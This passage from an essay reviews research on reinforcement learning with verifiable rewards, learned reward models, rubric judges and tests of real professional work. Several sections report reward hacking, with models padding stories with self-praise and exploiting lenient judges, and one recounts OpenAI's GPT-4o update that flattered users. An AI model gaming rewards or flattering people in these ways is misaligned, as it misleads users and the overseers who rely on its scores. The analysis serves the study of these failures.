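*Reasoning Gym* (2025) reports more encouraging results for distant skills. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues wrote over 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers, then trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on one category at a time. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games added 22 points in algebra, even though the model remained poor at the games. After training on algebra, its score on puzzles like those in Chollet's ARC fell from 6.5% to 4.2%.

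Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on the same kind of mathematics problems and tested them on MATH. The Qwen model gained 9.7 points, while a Llama model of the same size gained 1.1, even though it trained for longer. Most published experiments on transfer use Qwen. A result that holds for Qwen but not for Llama probably depends on what Alibaba put into Qwen's pretraining.

Some skills transfer to new subjects better than others. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained models on mathematics problems while letting them write and run short programs. The models also used this skill on questions in physics, biology and business. On a mixed set of such questions, their 32-billion-parameter model scored 82.3%, compared with 68.5% for Qwen's own assistant model without the tool. The assistant model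 had a different training history, so the mathematics training doesn't account for the full 14-point difference. Still, knowing when to calculate something is useful in many subjects and requires no subject-specific facts.

### Changing the questions and the reward separately

In all these experiments, the model was trained on questions with definite answers, and a verifier scored its responses. If its conversation fails to improve, either the questions or the scoring could be the cause. Yin, Fu and colleagues varied the two separately in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). They used the same algorithm to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions in many subjects, or ordinary requests to a chatbot. The reward came from a verifier or from a reward model, which scored the whole response without seeing any correct answer.

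In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, another language model compares the tested model's response to each open-ended request with one from a version of GPT-4. The score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, and AlpacaEval's is adjusted so that responses don't win merely by being longer.

| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–26 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
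| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Someone who agrees with Amodei can point to the second row. The model was trained only on mathematics and rewarded only for correct answers. Its win rate on open-ended requests rose from 4.3% to 29.9%, and its programming score rose by 24 points.

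Someone who agrees with Karpathy can point to the last row. Training on chat with a reward model produced twice that win rate, and more checkable questions did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B started from the same model, trained on 46 times as many web questions with a verifier, and won 30.3% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. A verifier that checks only the final answer cannot reward a clear explanation or a considerate tone.

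In the last row, the model trained on chat prompts nearly matched the mathematics-trained copy on MATH-500, although only 4.4% of its prompts were about mathematics or statistics and its training used no answer key. It fell behind only on the hardest problems, in AIME. This is also surprising if verifiers are what made models good at mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have partly learned what correct reasoning looks like. The result also fits Cheng and colleagues' explanation, since this model had already learned a good deal of mathematics that many kinds of training could bring out.

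### Learning how to answer

Before it was trained on mathematics problems with a verifier, Qwen3-4B-Base did not work well as a chatbot. On a quarter of Arena-Hard requests, it kept writing until it hit the 4,096-token limit. After the training, this happened on 3% of them. A model that learns to address the question and then stop will win many more comparisons, whether or not its other abilities have improved.

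The timing suggests that learning the format of a response explains a good part of the gain. The model's AlpacaEval score was 3.0% after one pass through the mathematics problems and 27.2% after five, and ten more passes added less than 3 points. Over the same period, its HumanEval score fell from 58.5% to 7.3% and then rose to 81.1%. Yin and colleagues attribute such early swings to how quickly each copy of the model learned the response format, which is more plausible than a model forgetting how to program and relearning it from mathematics problems.

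Another run of the experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to behave as an assistant. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while training on chat with a reward model raised it to 35.1%. But the mathematics training also raised its MATH-500 score by only 3 points, so there may have been little improvement to transfer, which makes the result weaker evidence against transfer.

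A less noticed result from the same paper avoids that problem. Yin and colleagues took the version of the Qwen model that had already finished its chat training and trained it on mathematics with a verifier. Its AlpacaEval score dropped from 61.2% to 52.2%, its Arena-Hard score rose by less than a point, and its MATH-500 score rose by about one point. The mathematics training did not clearly improve a model that could already hold a conversation, and may have made it worse at conversation. One run of one small model cannot settle the question that Amodei and Patel were arguing about, but this experiment comes closer to testing it than the others do.

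Formatting can distort scores in mathematics too. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model whose MATH-500 score rose from 13% to 65% after it practised finding counterexamples to false theorems. On GSM8K, where the starting model already wrote its answers in the right form, the score rose from 83% to 88%, and the paper treats this as the clearer measure of better reasoning. Training by imitation alone did not raise the GSM8K score.

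Some gains are real, though. Yin and colleagues sorted the mistakes on MATH-500 into faulty reasoning and faulty formatting, and found that almost all of the improvement came from better reasoning. Formatting is a bigger worry when a model with little or no training as an assistant jumps from a very low score on a test unlike its training problems, as in the CoQA and ACPBench results above.

### Does RL add ability or bring it out?

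Cheng and colleagues' explanation depends on the claim that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. Researchers have argued over this claim since 2025. The same can't be said of AlphaZero's training, which started from random moves.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RL teaches a model to solve new kinds of problem or only makes existing solutions more likely. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In the first case, the trained model should stay ahead however large k is, while in the second, the starting model should catch up as k grows.

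The RL-trained models were clearly better than their starting models with one attempt at each problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. RL had made the model concentrate on its most common approaches and lose some rarer ones that occasionally worked.

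A model given hundreds of attempts could sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the starting model's solutions to the hardest problems it had answered correctly. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. They also found that training a model to imitate a stronger teacher did expand what it could solve, presumably because the teacher's solutions contain ideas the student lacked.

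Work from 2026 mostly agrees about small models and mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given up to 64 attempts, the model solved all of them without RL. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, which would be one problem on a 30-problem exam.

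Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which words account for the gain from RL. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 10.0% on 120 AIME problems, with a version trained by RL on mathematics, which scored 19.3%. They then let the base model write the solutions, but used the RL model's first choice for the next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised the score to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, produced 35% of the gain.

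RL altered little of the text, but it taught the model where in a solution to change course. The later choices mattered more than the opening, and Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of those choices with fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait". Knowing where to change course would plausibly help with problems outside mathematics too.

RLVR should have trouble going beyond the starting model, because it learns nothing from problems that the model never solves. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that methods of this kind can make no progress if the starting model cannot produce any correct answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that ordinary RLVR has this limit but argues that a curriculum that orders problems by difficulty can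 overcome it.

Other results don't fit the pessimistic view. Cheng and colleagues repeated the pass@k test with models they had trained on all six areas. On AIME, the starting model caught up with the trained 7-billion-parameter model at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the trained 32-billion-parameter model kept its lead throughout. On zebra puzzles, which involve working out who lives in which house from a list of clues, RL expanded what both models could solve. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found the same for models that search for information over several steps, with the RL-trained agent's lead growing as the number of attempts increased.

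The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a thousand attempts. If RL raises its success on each step to 90%, it will complete the task 35% of the time. RL hasn't taught it any new steps, but it can now do a task that it almost never completed before. The paper on agents describes much the same mechanism, where RL favours strategies the model already had and the gain comes from combining them better.

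For work without a verifier, such as a policy memo, the dispute over whether RL adds new ability matters less than its participants suggest. Nobody can easily pick out the one good memo in 256 attempts, so the quality of the first attempt matters most. If RL on mathematics made first attempts at memos more reliable, it would be valuable even if it added no new ability.

The dispute helps predict where transfer will occur. If RL mostly brings out what the model learned in pretraining, mathematics practice should improve abilities the model already has but uses badly, such as programming, and should do little where the model lacks the knowledge. Most of the results above fit that prediction.

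### Small models and tests with answer keys

The largest models in these experiments have 32 billion parameters, and many have 4 billion or fewer. The training runs are tiny too. Yin and colleagues' mathematics run took 2.6 hours on eight graphics processors, or about 21 processor-hours, compared with over 400,000 for Khatri and colleagues' study of how RL scales. Such small runs are a poor guide to a leading laboratory's models, and the evidence about scale is mixed. Cheng and colleagues' larger model kept its lead on AIME, but their smaller one did not. Hu and colleagues, however, saw the losses outside mathematics grow as training continued. Amodei may have seen something in Anthropic's own runs that outsiders cannot reproduce with a 4-billion-parameter model.

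The tests of "other abilities" are narrower than their names suggest. LegalBench and MedQA have answer keys, and IFEval uses programs to check whether a response obeyed instructions such as a word limit. Choosing the right answer to a question about a contract is a different task from advising a client whether to sign it. Among the controlled experiments here, only Yin and colleagues' measured open-ended responses, with a language model as the judge. When they changed the judge, the mathematics-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 29.9% to 8.9% and the chat-trained model's from 61.2% to 21.9%. The models' order stayed the same, but the size of the gain depends on the judge.

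Amodei's prediction is about broad training, so an experiment with mathematics alone can't refute it. Cheng and colleagues come closest to testing it. They trained models on 92,000 problems from all six areas together and compared them with models that other groups had trained more narrowly from the same base models. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 45.2% on zebra puzzles. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics-focused model of the same size that easily beat theirs on AIME, scored 0.5%. This is a large benefit from broader training, but that training included zebra puzzles.

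Two of their tests, IFEval and LiveBench (a mixed collection of tasks), came from outside all six areas. At 7 billion parameters, the broadly trained model did slightly worse on both than General-Reasoner, which was trained mostly on science and mathematics. At 32 billion, it scored about the same as the best narrower model on IFEval, at about 55%, and higher on LiveBench, by 34.3% to 28.8%. Amodei would expect this pattern if breadth helps only once a model is large enough. However, the pattern rests on one test at one size, and LiveBench, like nearly everything else in these experiments, has an answer key.

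## Can scores be built for work that has no answer key?

Training on mathematics has done little for law in experiments so far, but a laboratory that wants better legal advice can try to build a score for it and train on that, instead of relying on transfer from mathematics. If laboratories can do this for any kind of work, Karpathy's boundary between checkable and uncheckable tasks will keep moving, and Amodei's forecast will need much less transfer to come true. Researchers have built several substitutes for a verifier that improve models. Their main weakness is that the score can keep rising after the work has stopped getting better.

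### Learning a score from people's choices

To build a reward model, researchers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A second model then learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices:

**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))**

If a reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. The reward model can score millions of answers during RL without further help from people. Yin and colleagues trained their best conversational model this way.

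The score is only an estimate of what people want. The 2020 paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that when researchers trained a model harder against such a score, the summaries improved at first. Then people began to like them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually summaries with higher scores tended to be the ones people liked less. A reward model can be accurate on ordinary summaries and still fail in this way, because RL moves the language model towards summaries unlike those that people compared.

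This is called over-optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its preferences, to compare the learned score with the "true" one. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem but didn't remove it. It also appeared in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), where reward-model scores for counselling and creative writing kept rising while results on separate tests of quality fell. Adding penalties during training let quality improve for much longer.

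Some tricks for raising a score are obvious to a reader. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a model that learned to end its creative writing responses with praise and justification of its own work. This padding made up 22% of its average response, compared with under 5% for a model trained with a reward model that writes out its judgments.

### From a rubric to a reward

A reward model gives a number without reasons. A rubric divides quality into criteria that another language model, the judge, can check one by one. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a strong model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, using a reference answer. The model labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. An answer earns the weight for a pitfall by avoiding the mistake.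 The reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all criteria.

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and the rubric has five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months needs urgent medical care | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Lists danger signs, such as trouble breathing | 0.7 | No | Yes |
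| Explains how to take a temperature | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Suggests giving fluids | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | **3.2 in all** | **1.9 / 3.2 = 0.59** | **2.2 / 3.2 = 0.69** |

RL would favour answer B, although it leaves out the most important advice.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. They tested models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a health test with criteria written by physicians. A model trained with rubrics scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one whose judge had no rubric. The score fell to 32.0% when the rubric writer had no reference answers, so part of the benefit came from the knowledge in those answers. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, also graded the tests, so some of the gain may reflect that model's grading biases.

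### Pleasing the judge and missing the point

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini was easy to exploit as a judge. They trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had three stronger models check the criteria for which the judge had newly given credit. All three rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% by the end. Often the judge had accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. With a better judge, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

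A better judge cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric. When the three strong models compared the model trained with the better judge to the original, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts if they used the rubric, but the original on 78.4% if they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but they can't list every way an answer could mislead.

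Adding up rubric criteria into a single score can itself make a model's answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on rubrics raised the model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the answer should not bury the advice to see a doctor.

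The researchers then grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Compared with ordinary rubric training, this raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8 and the HealthBench score to 35.0, but the score on the physicians' criteria was still well below the untrained model's.

A model applied the physicians' criteria in that experiment, so the results don't directly measure what doctors would think. Model judges can also disagree widely. When two of them compared answers to science questions without a rubric, one chose the untrained model's answer in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. For writing, though, both almost always chose the answer from the model trained on rubrics.

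People have also noticed improvements. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), most human raters preferred the trained model's answer in 50.7% of comparisons and the original model's in 8.7%. The study was small and the raters were not experts, so it is better evidence of whether the answers appeal to ordinary readers than of whether the advice is sound.

### Using the probability of a known answer

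If someone has already written a good answer, a laboratory can do without a judge. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, reward reasoning that makes the known answer more probable. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A program replaces the model's answer with the reference answer.
3. The program averages the probabilities that the model assigns to the reference answer's tokens after that reasoning.
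4. It subtracts the average that the model would assign without any reasoning, and counts a negative result as zero.

Suppose the reference answer has three tokens, and after reasoning the model gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is 0.55. If the average without the reasoning is 0.30, the reward is the difference, 0.25. Averaging works better than multiplying because one unexpected token has less effect. If the first probability drops to 0.01, the average falls only to 0.54, but the product falls by 80%.

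Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 77,000 questions outside mathematics. Its average score on four tests of general reasoning rose from 44.9 to 56.1. Ordinary RLVR, which uses rules to match the final answer, reached 54.7, so most of the improvement did not depend on the new reward. The new reward has the advantage of recognising correct answers in unfamiliar words. In a sample of human-marked answers to general questions, the rules ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only 61% of the time, and the new reward did much better.

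RLPR extends training to more questions, but each one still needs a known answer. It would be a poor way to score the fuel-tax memo, because a memo with a different but equally sensible recommendation would earn a low reward.

### Recognising a better answer than the model usually writes

Many people can tell which of two stories is better without being able to write either. A language model has a generation-verification gap if it can likewise pick a better answer from its own attempts than it usually writes:

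**gap = V(N) − G**

G is the average quality of one attempt, and V(N) is the average quality of the attempt the model picks from N. For two attempts, the gap V(N) − G depends on how much they differ in quality and how reliably the model picks the better one. If they differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model picks the better one 70% of the time, choosing raises average quality by 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. The gap is zero if the attempts are equally good or the model can only guess, and negative if the model picks the worse attempt more often than the better one.

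In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in short fiction. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote several stories for each prompt, compared every pair and chose the story that won most often. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, then compared the chosen story with other stories by the same small model. The chosen stories won more than half the time, even when the small model had only two to choose from. Their advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model.

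Motwani and colleagues then based a reward on the gap. At each training step, the model wrote eight stories for a prompt. A frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs, and each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. At first the only criterion was whether a story followed the prompt. Every 100 steps the researchers added another, such as plot, character or pacing, until there were 13. The newest criterion always counted for half the reward. They kept adding criteria because, when they trained on one alone, overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined, even as the model kept improving on that criterion.

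With a fixed rubric, the training reward rose almost to its maximum while GPT-5.2 found no consistent improvement in the stories. The changing rubric did much better:

| Comparison | Judge | Share won |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric against the original model | GPT-5.2 | 57.5% |
| Changing rubric against the original model | GPT-5.2 | 73.9% |
| Changing rubric against the original model | Three people | 70.5% |
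| Changing rubric against the 8-billion-parameter model | GPT-5.2 | 40.0% |

The human judges' result is the most important because it shows that a model can improve at subjective work using only its own judgment and a list of criteria. The three judges, all professionals with creative writing experience, each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote which. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. Before training, the small model won only 12.1% of its comparisons with the larger one, so it closed much of the gap.

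But the model started from a low level and still lost to the larger model more often than it won. The judge also stayed the same, so the method must stop working once the model's stories differ in ways the judge cannot recognise. A leading laboratory could use a much better judge, but the model it was trying to improve would also start out writing much better stories.

### When the judge has the same blind spots

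A model that makes a mistake because it doesn't know something may also miss that mistake when it judges its own work. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested this on programming problems, where unit tests could show whether the judge was right. Judges without a reference solution often accepted programs that failed the tests. Asking a judge to solve the problem first helped only if the judge could solve it, and made the smallest judge worse. Changing one word in the instructions switched some judges from too strict to too lenient.

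Judging facts raises a related problem. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models invented facts and found that the models learned to recognise a correct fact before they could produce it. Training could use this gap. But when the researchers later taught the models a new answer to the same question, the models gave the new answer but often still accepted the old one as correct too. A model like this, used as a judge, could reward a legal memo that relied on a repealed law.

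### When checking is harder than producing

Using a model as a judge makes most sense if judging work is easier than doing it, but Jason Wei's diet example showed that it isn't always easier. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the product may be unable to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Writing a program with a hidden security flaw can be much easier than checking that a program has none.

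One reply is that the checker can demand evidence. If the author supplies the two primes, checking their product is easy. The checker can also send back any program that is too complicated to follow. Confirming a flaw that someone else has found is usually much easier than finding it, so one model could look for problems in another's work and a person could check any it finds.

These are good replies, and they apply to much of the fuel-tax memo. A checker can require a source for every figure and reject calculations it cannot follow. But confirming the flaws a critic has found doesn't show that there are no others. RL makes this worse because it rewards any error the judge misses just as it rewards good work. Evidence also cannot settle a disagreement about whether lower emissions are worth the extra cost to drivers.

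### What OpenAI has disclosed

Labs already use such rewards to train their main models. DeepSeek added reward models when it built R1. OpenAI attributed its 2025 olympiad result partly to methods for hard-to-verify tasks, but did not describe the methods. It has said more about two cases where such rewards went wrong.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main reward signal. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had thought the model seemed slightly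 "off", but OpenAI released it because users in a trial had rated it well.

A more accurate reward model might not have prevented this, because real users had rated the update well. The problem was that an answer can please someone at the time and still be bad for them.

In the second case, OpenAI trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward that accidentally favoured metaphors about mythical creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The personality produced only 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the goblin mentions, and the habit spread to other modes during training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the habit too.

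OpenAI explained these rewards because they had failed publicly, so the two cases don't show how often such rewards work well. They do show that a small error in a reward can affect a leading model for months. The goblins were easy to notice and count, but a reward that slightly favoured confident advice over sound advice would be much harder to detect.

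## Do high scores predict good work outside the tests?

A model may do everything a test checks and still neglect something that matters to the person who needs the work, so test scores can mislead, much as users' ratings of the flattering GPT-4o did. When researchers have asked people to judge whole pieces of work, models have done much worse than on automatic tests, although the newest models are improving quickly on both.

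### Code that passes its tests

Software is a good place to make the comparison. A test suite can check whether code gives the right output, but the people who maintain a project will also have to read and change its code for years.

In a small study, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with human review (*Research Update*, 2025). It gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the projects' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third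 of the time the whole task had taken.

Four solutions is a small sample, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) addresses both problems. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with human-screened tests. The solutions came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

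Maintainers' decisions depend partly on taste, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written solutions that their projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other code or did not fix the bug.

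The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a reviewer's comments. This difference probably explains part of the gap. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that projects accepted agents' code when the agents acted on reviewers' comments until the code met the reviewers' expectations. METR also thinks that better instructions could solve many of the problems, and does not claim that the models cannot pass review.

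OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that tests can also be too strict. METR looked for such cases by showing the maintainers 31 solutions that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected valid code on only one of the 27 tasks. On this benchmark, at least, the tests overstated the models' usefulness far more often than they understated it.

METR's results don't settle whether the gap is shrinking, as Amodei would expect. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores did, which suggests the gap is widening. But when METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a very large margin of error.

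METR's trial in early 2025 found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, but this has probably changed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models speed them up, though it is hard to tell by how much because many developers declined to join the follow-up trial. They did not want to do any of their work without AI (METR, 2026), so the trial probably missed people who benefit a great deal. Their refusal is also some evidence that the tools are useful.

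### Jobs that professionals set and judge

For *GDPval*, professionals in 44 occupations gave OpenAI tasks based on their own work, and their peers compared each model's result with an expert's. When OpenAI released *GDPval* in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in over 80% of them.

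GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% on another test of professional work. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects came from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators then judge whether it is at least as good as what the paid professional delivered.

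The mid-2026 figures in the table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November figures come from Anthropic's comparisons at the launch of Fable 5.2, which Hinchcliffe reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

| Reported | System | Projects done to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at release | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
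| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

In about a year, the best result rose from 6 of the 240 projects to about 99. Part of the earlier increase came from a better set-up. In the mid-2026 round, each agent had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work until it judged the work acceptable or the money ran out. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for each of the other two models.

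Much of the gap between GPT-5.5's two scores probably comes from the different kinds of work tested. Many *GDPval* tasks ask for a document or a spreadsheet, which language models produce easily, while many freelance projects require someone to use design or animation software and notice when the result looks wrong. A model could therefore score close to expert level on one reasonable sample of professional work and near the bottom on another.

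Even a perfect score on both tests would not show how well a model handles work that is less clearly defined. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. In an ordinary job, an architect may spend weeks finding out what a client wants before anyone could write a brief that clear.

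The Remote Labor Index also tried replacing its human evaluators with a model, adjusting this judge until it agreed with people's overall verdict on older systems. When used on new systems, the judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the human figure. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. An automatic score like this can therefore help show which model is better but still be badly wrong about whether either is good enough to use.

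The projects that AI completed first don't fit the verifier's law well. Scale Labs found that the early successes were mostly in audio editing, images such as logos and advertisements, report writing and data retrieval. Nobody can check a logo against an answer key. Pretraining data included an enormous number of images and reports, so for this work the supply of examples may have mattered more than the ease of checking.

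The Center for AI Safety also found that models did no worse on the longer freelance projects, whereas in programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music that a skilled person would write down quickly.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a smaller test on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. The work on every task would still have needed revision or been unusable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest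 tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics.

A model can score 65% and still produce no usable work, because a piece of work usually has to meet all its requirements. If a job has ten independent requirements, a model with a 65% chance of meeting each has a 1.3% chance of meeting them all, while a model with a 95% chance of meeting each has a 60% chance. A model could therefore improve for years without finishing a job, then suddenly begin to finish many. The Remote Labor Index may be recording such a change.

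The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on ones that called for judgment. Even with many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 designed a chart cluttered with far too much information. But Epoch had dropped a simpler charting task from the test because the same model could now do it acceptably on most first tries. Removing tasks that AI has mastered makes its score lower than it would be on the original set. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that these newer models did not meet Epoch's standard for employees either.

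### Easy questions and good stories

A person who delegates work needs to know how often the result will be wrong, but most tests give a model only one try at each question. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions for *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

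Much of that drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time. The lower figure mostly reflects how a small error rate adds up over repeated use, rather than a new weakness. A clerk who handled 1,000 simple forms with 97% accuracy would get 30 wrong.

The exam also makes models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five existing models had got it wrong in four attempts and the failure would seem absurd to an ordinary reader. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception. Yet every question has a definite answer that a program can check. Models can prove new theorems and still miscount mugs, so the fact that a task is easy to verify has not been enough to make models reliable at it.

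Fiction is at the other extreme, since no key can say how a story should continue. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, compared 28 open-weight models with professional authors, including ones whose stories had appeared in *The New Yorker*. Sui gave a model the story up to a certain sentence, let it write the next one, and compared that with the author's. One measure was how much each sentence surprised the model:

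**surprise = −(1/n) Σ log p(word | everything before it)**

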